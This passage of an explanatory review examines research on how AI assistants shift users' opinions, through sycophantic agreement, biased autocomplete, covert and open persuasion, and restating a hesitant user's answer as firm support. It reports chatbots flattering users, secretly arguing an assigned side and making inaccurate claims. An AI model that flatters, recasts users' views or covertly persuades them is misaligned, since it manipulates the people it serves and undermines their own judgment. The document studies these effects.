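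The comparison may also understate the effect of agreement, because the baseline model was already sycophantic. In a separate test, the baseline model agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% of the time on one set of questions where a neutral model would score 50%. Telling such a model to be more agreeable changes its behavior less than it would change a neutral model's.

### Agreement without the compliments

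In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) separated praise from agreement in an experiment on driverless cars. Their 224 participants talked to a chatbot that either adapted its position to theirs or kept presenting both sides, and whose tone was either complimentary or neutral. The complimentary, adaptive version could tell someone worried about safety that the concern was thoughtful and showed "that you are being a responsible consumer", much like calling the car-ban user "fairness-minded".

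Participants' attitudes to driverless cars remained largely unchanged, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the study. Adapting to the user made the chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust when its tone was neutral, but had the opposite effect when it was complimentary, perhaps because praise and agreement together looked like an attempt to please.

People may be more willing to accept a restatement from an assistant they trust. If the result carries over, users could be less likely to question a plain "So you support a ban once transit improves" than the same words followed by a compliment. Removing praise from an assistant's replies might therefore make users less likely to notice what it adds to their answers.

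Other studies are less consistent on whether people like sycophancy. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people trusted the approving chatbot more than the disapproving one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are compatible if people prefer some approval to criticism but dislike too much of it.

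### How confidence can rise while the average stays the same

An assistant that agrees with everyone pushes people with opposing views in opposite directions, so the changes can cancel out in an average, as they can with stance drift. The invented table below shows four people's ratings of a car ban, from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour), and how sure they are of their view, before and after talking to an agreeable assistant.

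| User | Rating before | Rating after | Certainty before | Certainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm supporter | 80 | 84 | 60% | 75% |
| Mild supporter | 60 | 60 | 40% | 55% |
| Mild opponent | 40 | 40 | 40% | 55% |
| Firm opponent | 20 | 16 | 60% | 75% |

The average rating stays at 50, but the average distance from the midpoint rises from 20 to 22. Rathje and colleagues call this kind of change extremity. Average certainty rises much more, from 50% to 65%. The two mild users become more certain even though their ratings don't change.

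An assistant's agreement can make users more certain of a view without making the view more extreme, because it seems to confirm the view but gives no reason to go further. Suppose a user is 60% sure that a ban would be good for the city, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The user believes the assistant is an independent adviser that agrees with 80% of correct views and 40% of mistaken ones. Agreement is then twice as likely if the user is right, so it doubles the odds to 3, making the user 75% sure. But if the assistant actually agrees with 90% of views whether they are right or wrong, its agreement is no evidence, and the user should still be 60% sure.

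How much confidence people gain should therefore depend on whether they know that the assistant tends to agree. Many people seem not to know this. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. In one of the experiments on imagined disputes, approval had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

Greater confidence can also be justified. On questions with a correct answer, Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant raised people's certainty by 0.14 standard deviations and made their answers more accurate. The more sycophantic assistant raised certainty further but improved accuracy less, though the difference in accuracy was not always statistically significant. Questions of value, such as whether cleaner air is worth longer journeys, have no correct answer to compare against, so it is harder to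 tell when someone has become too confident.

These experiments mostly test what happens when an assistant agrees with a view the user already holds. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had to say which way they leaned before they could continue, and the people discussing personal conflicts had already acted. The user who said "maybe" has not taken a side, so an assistant that answers "you support a ban" supplies an opinion and then agrees with it. If it did this to many undecided users, it would push them all in the same direction, so their changes would not cancel out in the average.

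## Experiments in which the assistant supplies the words or the frame

When an assistant restates a user's opinion, it gives the user a finished sentence for it, much as email programs and word processors suggest how to continue a sentence. Several experiments show that people who write with one-sided suggestions end up closer to the view the suggestions favor. In those experiments, though, the suggestions appeared while people were still working out what to say, whereas a restatement comes after the user has answered.

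### Finishing people's sentences

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to answer a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing, it suggested how to continue, and they could accept its suggestion by pressing tab. The researchers gave GPT-3 hidden instructions to explain why social media is good for society when assisting one group, and why it is bad when assisting the other.

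In early trials, GPT-3 tended to change sides when a writer argued strongly for the opposite view, as a sycophantic assistant would. The researchers therefore repeated these instructions as people wrote, inserting a reminder just before the writer's latest sentence.

Independent judges then labelled every sentence in the posts. People who wrote alone criticised social media in 38% of their sentences and praised it in 28%. The positive assistant made people about twice as likely to praise social media, and the critical one about twice as likely to criticise it. People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the AI. The effect was largest for people who finished quickly, but it was still clear for those who spent four to six minutes on their post.

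In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved opinions 0.19 standard deviations the other way. People's reported opinions changed less than their posts, which had shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations. Some participants probably kept sentences in their posts that they only half believed.

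Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought beforehand, because stating an opinion first might have affected what they wrote. These recollections also differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on the assistant. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people misremembered their earlier view, as many did in the choice blindness research after accepting an altered answer.

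Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias. Only 10% of those whose views it supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it opposed. About a third of those whose views it supported thought it had influenced their argument, compared with a fifth of those whose views it opposed.

The experiment covered a single topic on which few people have fixed opinions, and the assistant was much more one-sided than most real ones.

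### Suggestions compared with a list of arguments

Reading an argument can change someone's mind even if they don't use it in their own essay. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's writing suggestions influence people more than reading an argument does. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total.

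In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, and another received pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words each from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise the study's purpose (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

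Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), where 3 meant "not sure". Those who received suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The list of arguments had a smaller effect.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that some of the influence comes from people working the AI's views into their own writing, a form of self-persuasion. The difference between the effects of suggestions and a list of arguments may also reflect attention. A person can skim a list in a few seconds, but a suggestion appears at the cursor whenever they pause, so they may read the arguments more carefully and more often.

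The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote, which the 2023 study had not done. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal or conservative depending on the issue. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes an example in which a participant typed "In my view," and the AI added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI again moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote without it did not change.

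About three quarters of participants with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Some of the others may have noticed the bias, but some may have had no opinion or disliked the suggestions for other reasons. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

### People who accepted no suggestions

About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words. They most closely resemble a user who reads "you support a ban" and replies without repeating it.

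Dolan reports that opinions shifted even in this group. Williams-Ceci is less definite, saying that opinions shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean that the researchers found a shift in the group by itself, or only that they included the group in the overall average. If these people had not moved, the others would have had to move by about 0.7 points to produce the average of half a point, which is possible.

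People also chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who refused may already have been more confident or more opposed to the AI's view. A fairer test would randomly prevent some people from accepting the suggestions they see.

If reading suggestions is enough to change opinions, this may be because they bring certain arguments to mind. Someone who has just read several sentences about clean air may think of air quality first when asked about a car ban. Williams-Ceci mentions this explanation, known as biased scanning, and two others that depend on what people write. People might infer their opinion from their own essay, or adjust it to avoid the discomfort of having written something they don't believe. The experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart and did not test whether the shift lasted.

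### Warnings before and after

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones help people resist misinformation.

A warning about false claims prompts people to check whether statements are true, which may not help when the statements are reasonable but all favour one side. A user can check the claim that a car ban would make the air cleaner and find it true. Even if they know that the assistant favours bans, they still have to think of the objections it left out. Warning people afterwards may also be too late, because they have already written the essay. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might need to appear next to the biased suggestions.

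Röttger and colleagues also found that warnings made no clear difference when an AI wrote a whole paragraph on someone's behalf. Some writers had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing the AI's paragraph, and again before choosing between it and their own, with messages such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". They edited the AI's text about as often as writers who saw no pop-up, and were just as likely to prefer it. The experiment did not measure whether people's opinions changed.

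Awareness of an AI's bias may reduce its influence more when the AI argues openly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that, in conversations about economic misconceptions, chatbots were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased. A user can dismiss a chatbot's argument as the chatbot's opinion, but this is harder when the AI's words continue the user's own sentence. A restatement falls in between, because the assistant writes it but presents it as the user's view.

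### Did the frame or the argument change people's minds?

An assistant can also influence how people think about an issue by choosing which values to discuss. This is called *framing*. For example, the word "fairness-minded" presents the car ban as a question of fairness rather than convenience or cost.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether framing alone changes opinions. The researchers asked 336 Americans to rate their support for defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase), before and after talking to one of three chatbots. The table shows each chatbot's instructions and the average change in support.

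| Chatbot | Told to persuade? | Told to use fiscal conservatism? | Average change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | Yes | Yes | −0.44 |
| Neutral | No | No | −0.25 |
| Increase | Yes | Yes | +0.18 |

The study did not separate framing from argument. The instructions for both value-framed chatbots included the words "Persuasively convince the user", while the neutral chatbot had to avoid persuading anyone. Any difference from the neutral chatbot could therefore come from the frame, the attempt to persuade or both. Comparing the two persuasive chatbots does not isolate the frame's effect either, because they used the same value to argue for opposite conclusions.

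Wise and colleagues write that all three chatbots gave the same facts, but people seem to have heard different arguments. Some liberals who raised their ratings after talking to the Increase chatbot had learned about the military's role in infrastructure and technology. A study could isolate framing by having two chatbots make the same argument for the same policy, one presenting it as a matter of thrift and the other as a matter of fairness.

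The effect was also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Support rose by 0.43 points more with the Increase chatbot than with the neutral one (p = 0.009), but the Decrease chatbot's effect was not statistically distinguishable from the neutral chatbot's (p = 0.41). Ratings fell significantly among people who used the Decrease chatbot, but they also fell somewhat with the neutral one, so discussing the budget with any chatbot may explain much of the drop. The researchers excluded 178 of the 514 people they recruited, for reasons such as connection errors, incomplete surveys or too few messages. If people were more likely to leave when they disliked their chatbot's politics, the remaining groups would not be comparable.

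Wise and colleagues report that many participants reacted against a chatbot that opposed their values. They say that 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the Increase chatbot "backfired", but their breakdown shows that 32 of these liberals did not change their rating and only seven lowered it. Among conservatives who talked to the Decrease chatbot, 34% raised their rating, compared with 26% of those who talked to the neutral one. With 35 people in each group, that difference is three people.

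The participants' written explanations are more informative about restatement. One moderate first wrote that defence spending was "just a little too much" and that a small cut would be right. After talking to the Decrease chatbot, the same person wrote that spending was too high and that "the budget should be cut". The car-ban user's "maybe" disappeared in a similar way, but this participant dropped the qualifications in their own words, after the chatbot had argued for cuts throughout the conversation.

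### Before or after the user has an answer

Autocomplete can influence people before they have decided what to say. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people right after they used an assistant like the one in the 2023 study, playing back each person's typing to help them recall their thoughts. One described pausing to compose a thought and then seeing a suggestion appear: "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers began asking whether they agreed with the suggestions instead of what they thought themselves. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

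Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 study. When people saw at least one suggestion about a topic, such as loneliness, the odds that it appeared in their post were roughly four times as high. The odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. Some of this link must come from people's writing shaping the suggestions, because GPT-3 based them on what people had already typed. But the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, and people with the positive assistant still wrote about different topics from people with the critical one.

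Even when people edited a suggestion, they often kept its main idea. One person accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall", unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms, but left in the claim that social media is good. A user might similarly correct "you support a ban" to "I might support a ban" and still discuss the ban in terms of support.

A restatement should influence users less than autocomplete does, because it comes after they have sent their answer and can't interrupt them as they write. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his.

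Some evidence for this approach comes from a test of reasoning. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people read a set of documents and wrote an essay defending a decision. People who started alone wrote better essays than those who had an AI model from the beginning when they had 30 minutes, but worse ones when they had only 10. The study measured essay quality, not changes of opinion, but it suggests that thinking first helps only if people have enough time.

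A user can type "Maybe, but the buses here are slow" in a few seconds, and may have barely started thinking about car bans when the AI restates the answer. The restatement would then work much like autocomplete. A longer answer also leaves the AI less room to add a view. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported its assigned side, compared with 62% when it finished a sentence the writer had begun.

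People sometimes prefer an AI's words to their own even when they have written first. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, participants wrote a paragraph before seeing the AI's version, and they preferred the AI's in 63% of cases. About half the time, they said this was because it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

### Other differences from a restatement

No experiment has compared autocomplete with restatement, but several differences between them suggest that a single restatement would influence opinions less.

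One difference between autocomplete and an assistant's restatement is that accepted autocomplete suggestions become part of the user's own post, usually in the first person. If people work out their opinions partly from what they have written, "I support a ban" in their own essay should affect them more than "you support a ban" in an assistant's message. Replying "yes, exactly" to the assistant may have an effect closer to that of autocomplete.

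Autocomplete also gives people more to read than a restatement, which may be one sentence with no argument. In the 2023 experiment, suggestions were on the screen for almost two minutes of a roughly four-minute writing session, and many included a new argument. *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) found that paragraph-length suggestions influenced the final text more than single sentences did.

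A restatement could also be more influential because it starts from what the user said, which may make it seem more acceptable than a suggestion from an assistant that always takes one side. Participants in the 2023 study accepted more suggestions when the assistant shared their views. But a restatement close to the user's view would shift that view less, so people could accept many small changes that each have little effect.

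A restatement also gives the user finished wording to repeat. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people's writing most resembled the AI's when they received a complete answer instead of an outline. The experiments tested a single writing session, but an assistant can restate the user's opinion several times in a conversation. Repetition might strengthen the effect or give the user more chances to notice the change.

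Each autocomplete assistant also favoured one side, so its effects on different people added up, whereas an ordinary assistant's effects might partly cancel out.

*AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) used a procedure that researchers could adapt to test restatement more directly. Pairs of people who disagreed about gun policy talked online, and in some pairs an AI offered one person three ways to rephrase a message they had drafted. The writer could send one of these, send the original or edit any version. Participants gave their views on gun regulation before and after the conversation. In an adapted experiment, the AI could keep the writer's "maybe" for half the participants and replace it with firm support for the others. Any difference between the two groups' later opinions would come from the added certainty.

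## How far chatbots move opinions

Without an experiment on restatements themselves, the best guide to their effect is research on whole conversations. Chatbots that openly argue for a position can move people by around ten points on a 100-point scale, while arguments made in passing seem to have far less effect. Restatements are also made in passing, but in them the assistant tells users what they think instead of arguing with them, so neither result applies directly.

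### Talking compared with reading

Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people's opinions 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than its message did, and conversations with the larger GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. Both differences were between three and four points.

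A chatbot may persuade people because it answers their particular objections, but the conversations also contained far more material than a short message, averaging seven turns and nine minutes. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so an average shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four.

A model's later training could matter more than its size. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small Llama model from about six points to nine. Ordinary preference training also uses a reward model, but it rewards replies that people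 like.

### A debate in which the chatbot gave ground

A much smaller experiment found no clear advantage for conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 Americans and had GPT-4o debate participants for at least ten minutes, arguing against each person's view on one of 50 topics. A control group instead read a single opposing statement and could search the web. On a five-point scale, people who debated the standard chatbot changed their ratings by 0.12 points more than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48).

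People's ratings still changed, by an average of 0.75 points in the control group and 0.87 in the debate group. These averages ignore direction, so they include people who moved away from the chatbot's position and people who just answered less consistently the second time. With about 84 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed an extra change of nearly half a point.

GPT-4o's ratings changed more than the participants' did. Jiang and colleagues found that after the debate its rating had moved by 1.2 points on average, and by about 1.5 points if it had received personal information about the participant. In 89 of 166 conversations, the gap between the two ratings narrowed mainly because the chatbot's rating moved, and in 36 it narrowed mainly because the person's did.

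An assistant that gives way like this could still make users more certain of their views, as one that agrees from the start can.

### Facts did more than listening

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Chatbots given the basic instruction, just to be as persuasive as they could, moved people's opinions 8.3 points. Those told to provide plenty of facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, the most of any strategy.

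The two strategies closest to restatement were significantly less persuasive than the basic instruction. In *deep canvassing*, the chatbot drew out and listened to the person's views before arguing. In *moral reframing*, it presented its position in terms of the person's own values, much as an assistant might describe a car ban in terms of fairness to someone who cares about fairness.

Listening may have left less time for arguments in a conversation of only nine minutes. Political campaigners use deep canvassing in person, where a listener may build more trust than a chatbot can. The result still counts against the idea that a chatbot gains much influence just by showing that it has heard someone.

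Access to what people had said also made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. In one experiment, some chatbots received the participant's first rating and written explanation, which is what an assistant has when it restates an answer. Across this and two other ways of using personal information, persuasion rose by an average of 0.43 points. These chatbots, however, had to argue for an assigned position. They could use a person's explanation to choose arguments, but nobody told them to reword it for the person.

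To see why the fact-based instruction worked, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced one more claim per conversation were, on average, 0.3 points more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. By that estimate, 15 extra claims would correspond to about 4.5 points more persuasion.

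This estimate comes from comparing strategies that also differed in other ways, and the correlation between claims and persuasion could plausibly lie between 0.05 and 0.99. *Just the Facts* (2026) provides a more direct test, using conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was much smaller when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Presenting the conversation as a debate did not detectably weaken the effect.

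Speed may give chatbots an advantage in persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others. The models were more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues and prepared in advance. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only if it was limited to human reply speed and message length.

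When a chatbot tells a user "You support a ban once transit improves," it gives no checkable fact about car bans. If the sentence influences the user's opinion, it must do so in some other way, for example by changing what the user believes they have said.

### More claims, less accuracy

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, according to another AI model that checked them on the web. Its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Instructing the most persuasive models to use facts made them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

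False claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. The 500 conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive moved people 15.9 points, and in them the chatbot made 22 claims on average, nearly 30% of which were inaccurate.

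A user can look up a factual claim, such as whether car bans reduce asthma. But to check whether the assistant has accurately restated their view on a ban, they can only compare its summary with their own answer.

### Facts do not help every model

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling chatbots to use facts does not reliably make them more persuasive. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The first experiment used the same fact-based instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues. The table shows how much each chatbot increased the share of people who took its side, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

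| Model | Plain instruction | Fact-based instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 points | 15.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 points | 12.7 points |

The fact-based instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect by 4.4 points, the only change clearly larger than chance would produce. Chen and colleagues describe the instruction as helping Claude and Grok, but those models' gains in this experiment were under one point, well within the margin of error.

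The two teams also measured persuasion differently. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged ratings on a 100-point scale, so a move from 20 to 45 on a car ban would count as a large shift. Chen and colleagues counted whether people took the chatbot's side, so the same move would count as no change, while a move from "maybe" to weak support would count in full. Facts might do more to soften opponents than to get undecided people to pick a side, which would help explain the disagreement.

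Another possibility is that newer models give plenty of facts without being asked. In the median conversation, the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614. That left the chatbot little to restate, and neither team tested the effect of restating by itself.

Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with a real campaign video on the immigration issue. The video increased support for the policy by 13.5 points, and the chatbots increased it by an average of 20.3 points.

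### From opinions to signatures

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments on whether chatbots can get people to act on an opinion. The participants, 14,779 UK adults, talked to a chatbot about one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

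The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found almost no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing (r = 0.05). In the second, they compared eight strategies and found no significant correlation (r = 0.18). With so few data points, they could have missed a moderate correlation. But giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign.

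Another of the eight strategies was identity labelling, which generally means describing someone as the kind of person who would act. The phrase "a thoughtful, fairness-minded view" is similar, although it describes the view and not the user. Like all the others, this strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. The chatbot also openly asked for a signature, so the label can't explain the whole increase.

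The effect on opinions was mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and the effect on signing was mostly among those who already did. An assistant's added interpretation might likewise affect what users do more than what they think. A mild supporter of car bans who reads "you support a ban" may see nothing to correct. If the assistant then offers to help write to the council, the user might send a letter they would not otherwise have written, even though their rating of the ban has not changed.

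### Warnings about open persuasion

Warnings seem to help when a chatbot argues openly, although they did not protect people from one-sided writing suggestions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short notice in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The notice explained that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked to a model that tried to change their view on housing or another political topic.

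On average, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval: 37% to 60%). Telling people which way the model would argue made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

Orchinik and Rand got the figure of about half by averaging the percentage reductions for each topic. The warning reduced the change by an average of 2.1 points, while people without a warning changed by 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. However, some of the 8.4 points may not be due to persuasion, because the model usually argued against people's first answer, and unusually high or low ratings tend to be less extreme the second time anyway. If so, the warning removed more than a quarter of the chatbot's influence.

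*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. The experiment covered UK policy issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive, and some participants saw the chatbot's instructions word for word. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) experiment on economic misconceptions, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their political party reduced persuasion by 28%. Those participants also pushed back more during the conversation.

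Warnings may be less effective when the AI's information is accurate. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. If people change their minds because they have learned something true, knowing that the AI was meant to persuade them gives them little reason to change back.

### Eight weeks of arguments in passing

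Many people use assistants mainly for recipes, emails or spreadsheets, and only occasionally discuss politics with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot can influence people under these conditions. For eight weeks, 3,160 people had access to one of two chatbots. One secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other was an ordinary chatbot, and some of its users also had one openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

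Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on such a question.

Part of this tenfold difference may come from timing. If Kalla measured attitudes straight after the open conversation, its effect had no time to fade, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old. If about 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the effect of the covert arguments.

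Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into persuasive conversations. This argument is also the best evidence that one-off restatements during other tasks may have little effect on political opinions. A user who mentions car bans once while asking for a bus timetable is unlikely to remember how the assistant summarized the remark.

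However, a small average can result from a larger effect on a few people. Suppose the policy came up for only one participant in ten, and the covert arguments moved those people by 0.34 standard deviations. The average across everyone would be 0.034, the same as if the topic had come up for everybody and hardly affected them. The small average would then mostly reflect how rarely people discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and anyone who regularly talks to an assistant about politics might be affected much more than the average.

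The covert chatbot also disagreed with people instead of rewording what they said. Someone with a settled view can recognise an opposing argument and dismiss it, even without knowing that the chatbot has a hidden goal. An added interpretation is presented as the user's own view, so they may not think to resist it. In the Swedish choice blindness experiments, altering an answer moved people's later ratings by 12 or 13 points within minutes, without any argument. That is a larger shift than the average persuasive conversation produced in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, though people may trust an assistant's summary less than their own questionnaire.

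The covert arguments also moved supporters and opponents closer together, whereas an assistant that turned every "maybe" into support would push opinions only towards support. Even a one-point shift in that direction could affect the result of a close local vote, though few of the people affected would notice that their opinions had changed.

Kalla's result fits with broader doubts about AI's influence outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that political campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to persuasive models, yet there is no evidence that those models are changing minds on a large scale. But this argument mainly concerns deliberate campaigns. If assistants gradually made people's opinions firmer through the way they summarized those opinions, there would be no campaign to discover, and the change might look like an ordinary trend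 in public opinion.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An assistant telling a user "You support a ban" fits neither description well, because it gives no reason to inspect and may not be trying to deceive anyone.

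### Chatbots without a side to argue

A chatbot can shift opinions even if nobody tells it to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed an issue with a voice chatbot and rated the issue on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). One version argued that things had not gone far enough and moved people 0.96 points in that direction, compared with a control group. Another argued that they had gone too far and moved people 0.38 points the other way. A "non-directive" version, which had no side to argue, moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

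The non-directive chatbot therefore had about as much influence as one of the two persuaders. The facts it mentioned may have favoured one side, or thinking about the issue may have led people to that view. The way it summed up their answers could also have contributed. The comparison cannot separate these causes.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested chatbots as discussion partners on a larger scale in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans about 65 policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour. Three quarters then discussed their topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest talked to a model about travel.

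After the discussions, 44% of people said the chatbot had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points for proposals about American politics and 1.30 points for proposals about AI. As in the study by Jiang and colleagues, these averages ignore the direction of change, so they include some ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. The six models had similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others.

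### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Hewitt and colleagues compared this influence with *deliberative polls* to judge whether it was good or bad. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them talk in small groups and question competing experts. The researchers then repeat the survey. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had already run such polls on the 65 proposals.

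The proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot discussions. This association was statistically significant for both the political (p = 0.02) and AI proposals (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no association among people who talked about travel. They treat the association for the political and AI proposals as initial evidence that the models' influence was desirable.

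This standard is attractive because people who disagree about car bans might still agree on a fair way to discuss them, so no one has to decide in advance which opinion is right. But it assumes that two processes that change opinions in similar ways are probably similar in quality. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots may change minds by quite different means, and warn developers not to train models to match the polls.

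How an assistant changes opinions matters as well as how much it changes them. Suppose a deliberative poll raises average support for a car ban by five points because people learn how other cities improved their buses before banning cars. An assistant could produce the same rise by restating hesitant users' answers as support for a ban. The two changes would count the same on the benchmark, although only the people in the poll would have gained a reason for their new opinion.

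A correlation can also miss a bias that affects every proposal equally. The table below uses invented figures to show how average support for four transport proposals changes, in points out of 100, after a deliberative poll and after conversations with two assistants.

| Proposal | Deliberative poll | Assistant that informs | Assistant that turns "maybe" into support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars from the centre | −2 | −1 | +9 |
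| Cut bus fares | +6 | +3 | +13 |
| Raise parking charges | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Build more cycle lanes | +4 | +2 | +12 |

The informing assistant has half the poll's effect on each proposal. The other assistant has the same effect plus ten points, because it treats hesitation as support. Both assistants' effects correlate perfectly with the poll's, because halving or doubling every number in a column, or adding the same amount to each, does not change a correlation. The correlation therefore cannot show whether an assistant has too much influence. A reader would have to look at individual proposals to notice that the second assistant raised support for a car ban while deliberation lowered it. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences of this kind one by one.

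The polls have limits too. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and people who distrust the experts may not accept the result as neutral. If chatbots learned about an issue from the same sources the organisers used, they could reproduce the same mistakes and still score well. Opinions and facts also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

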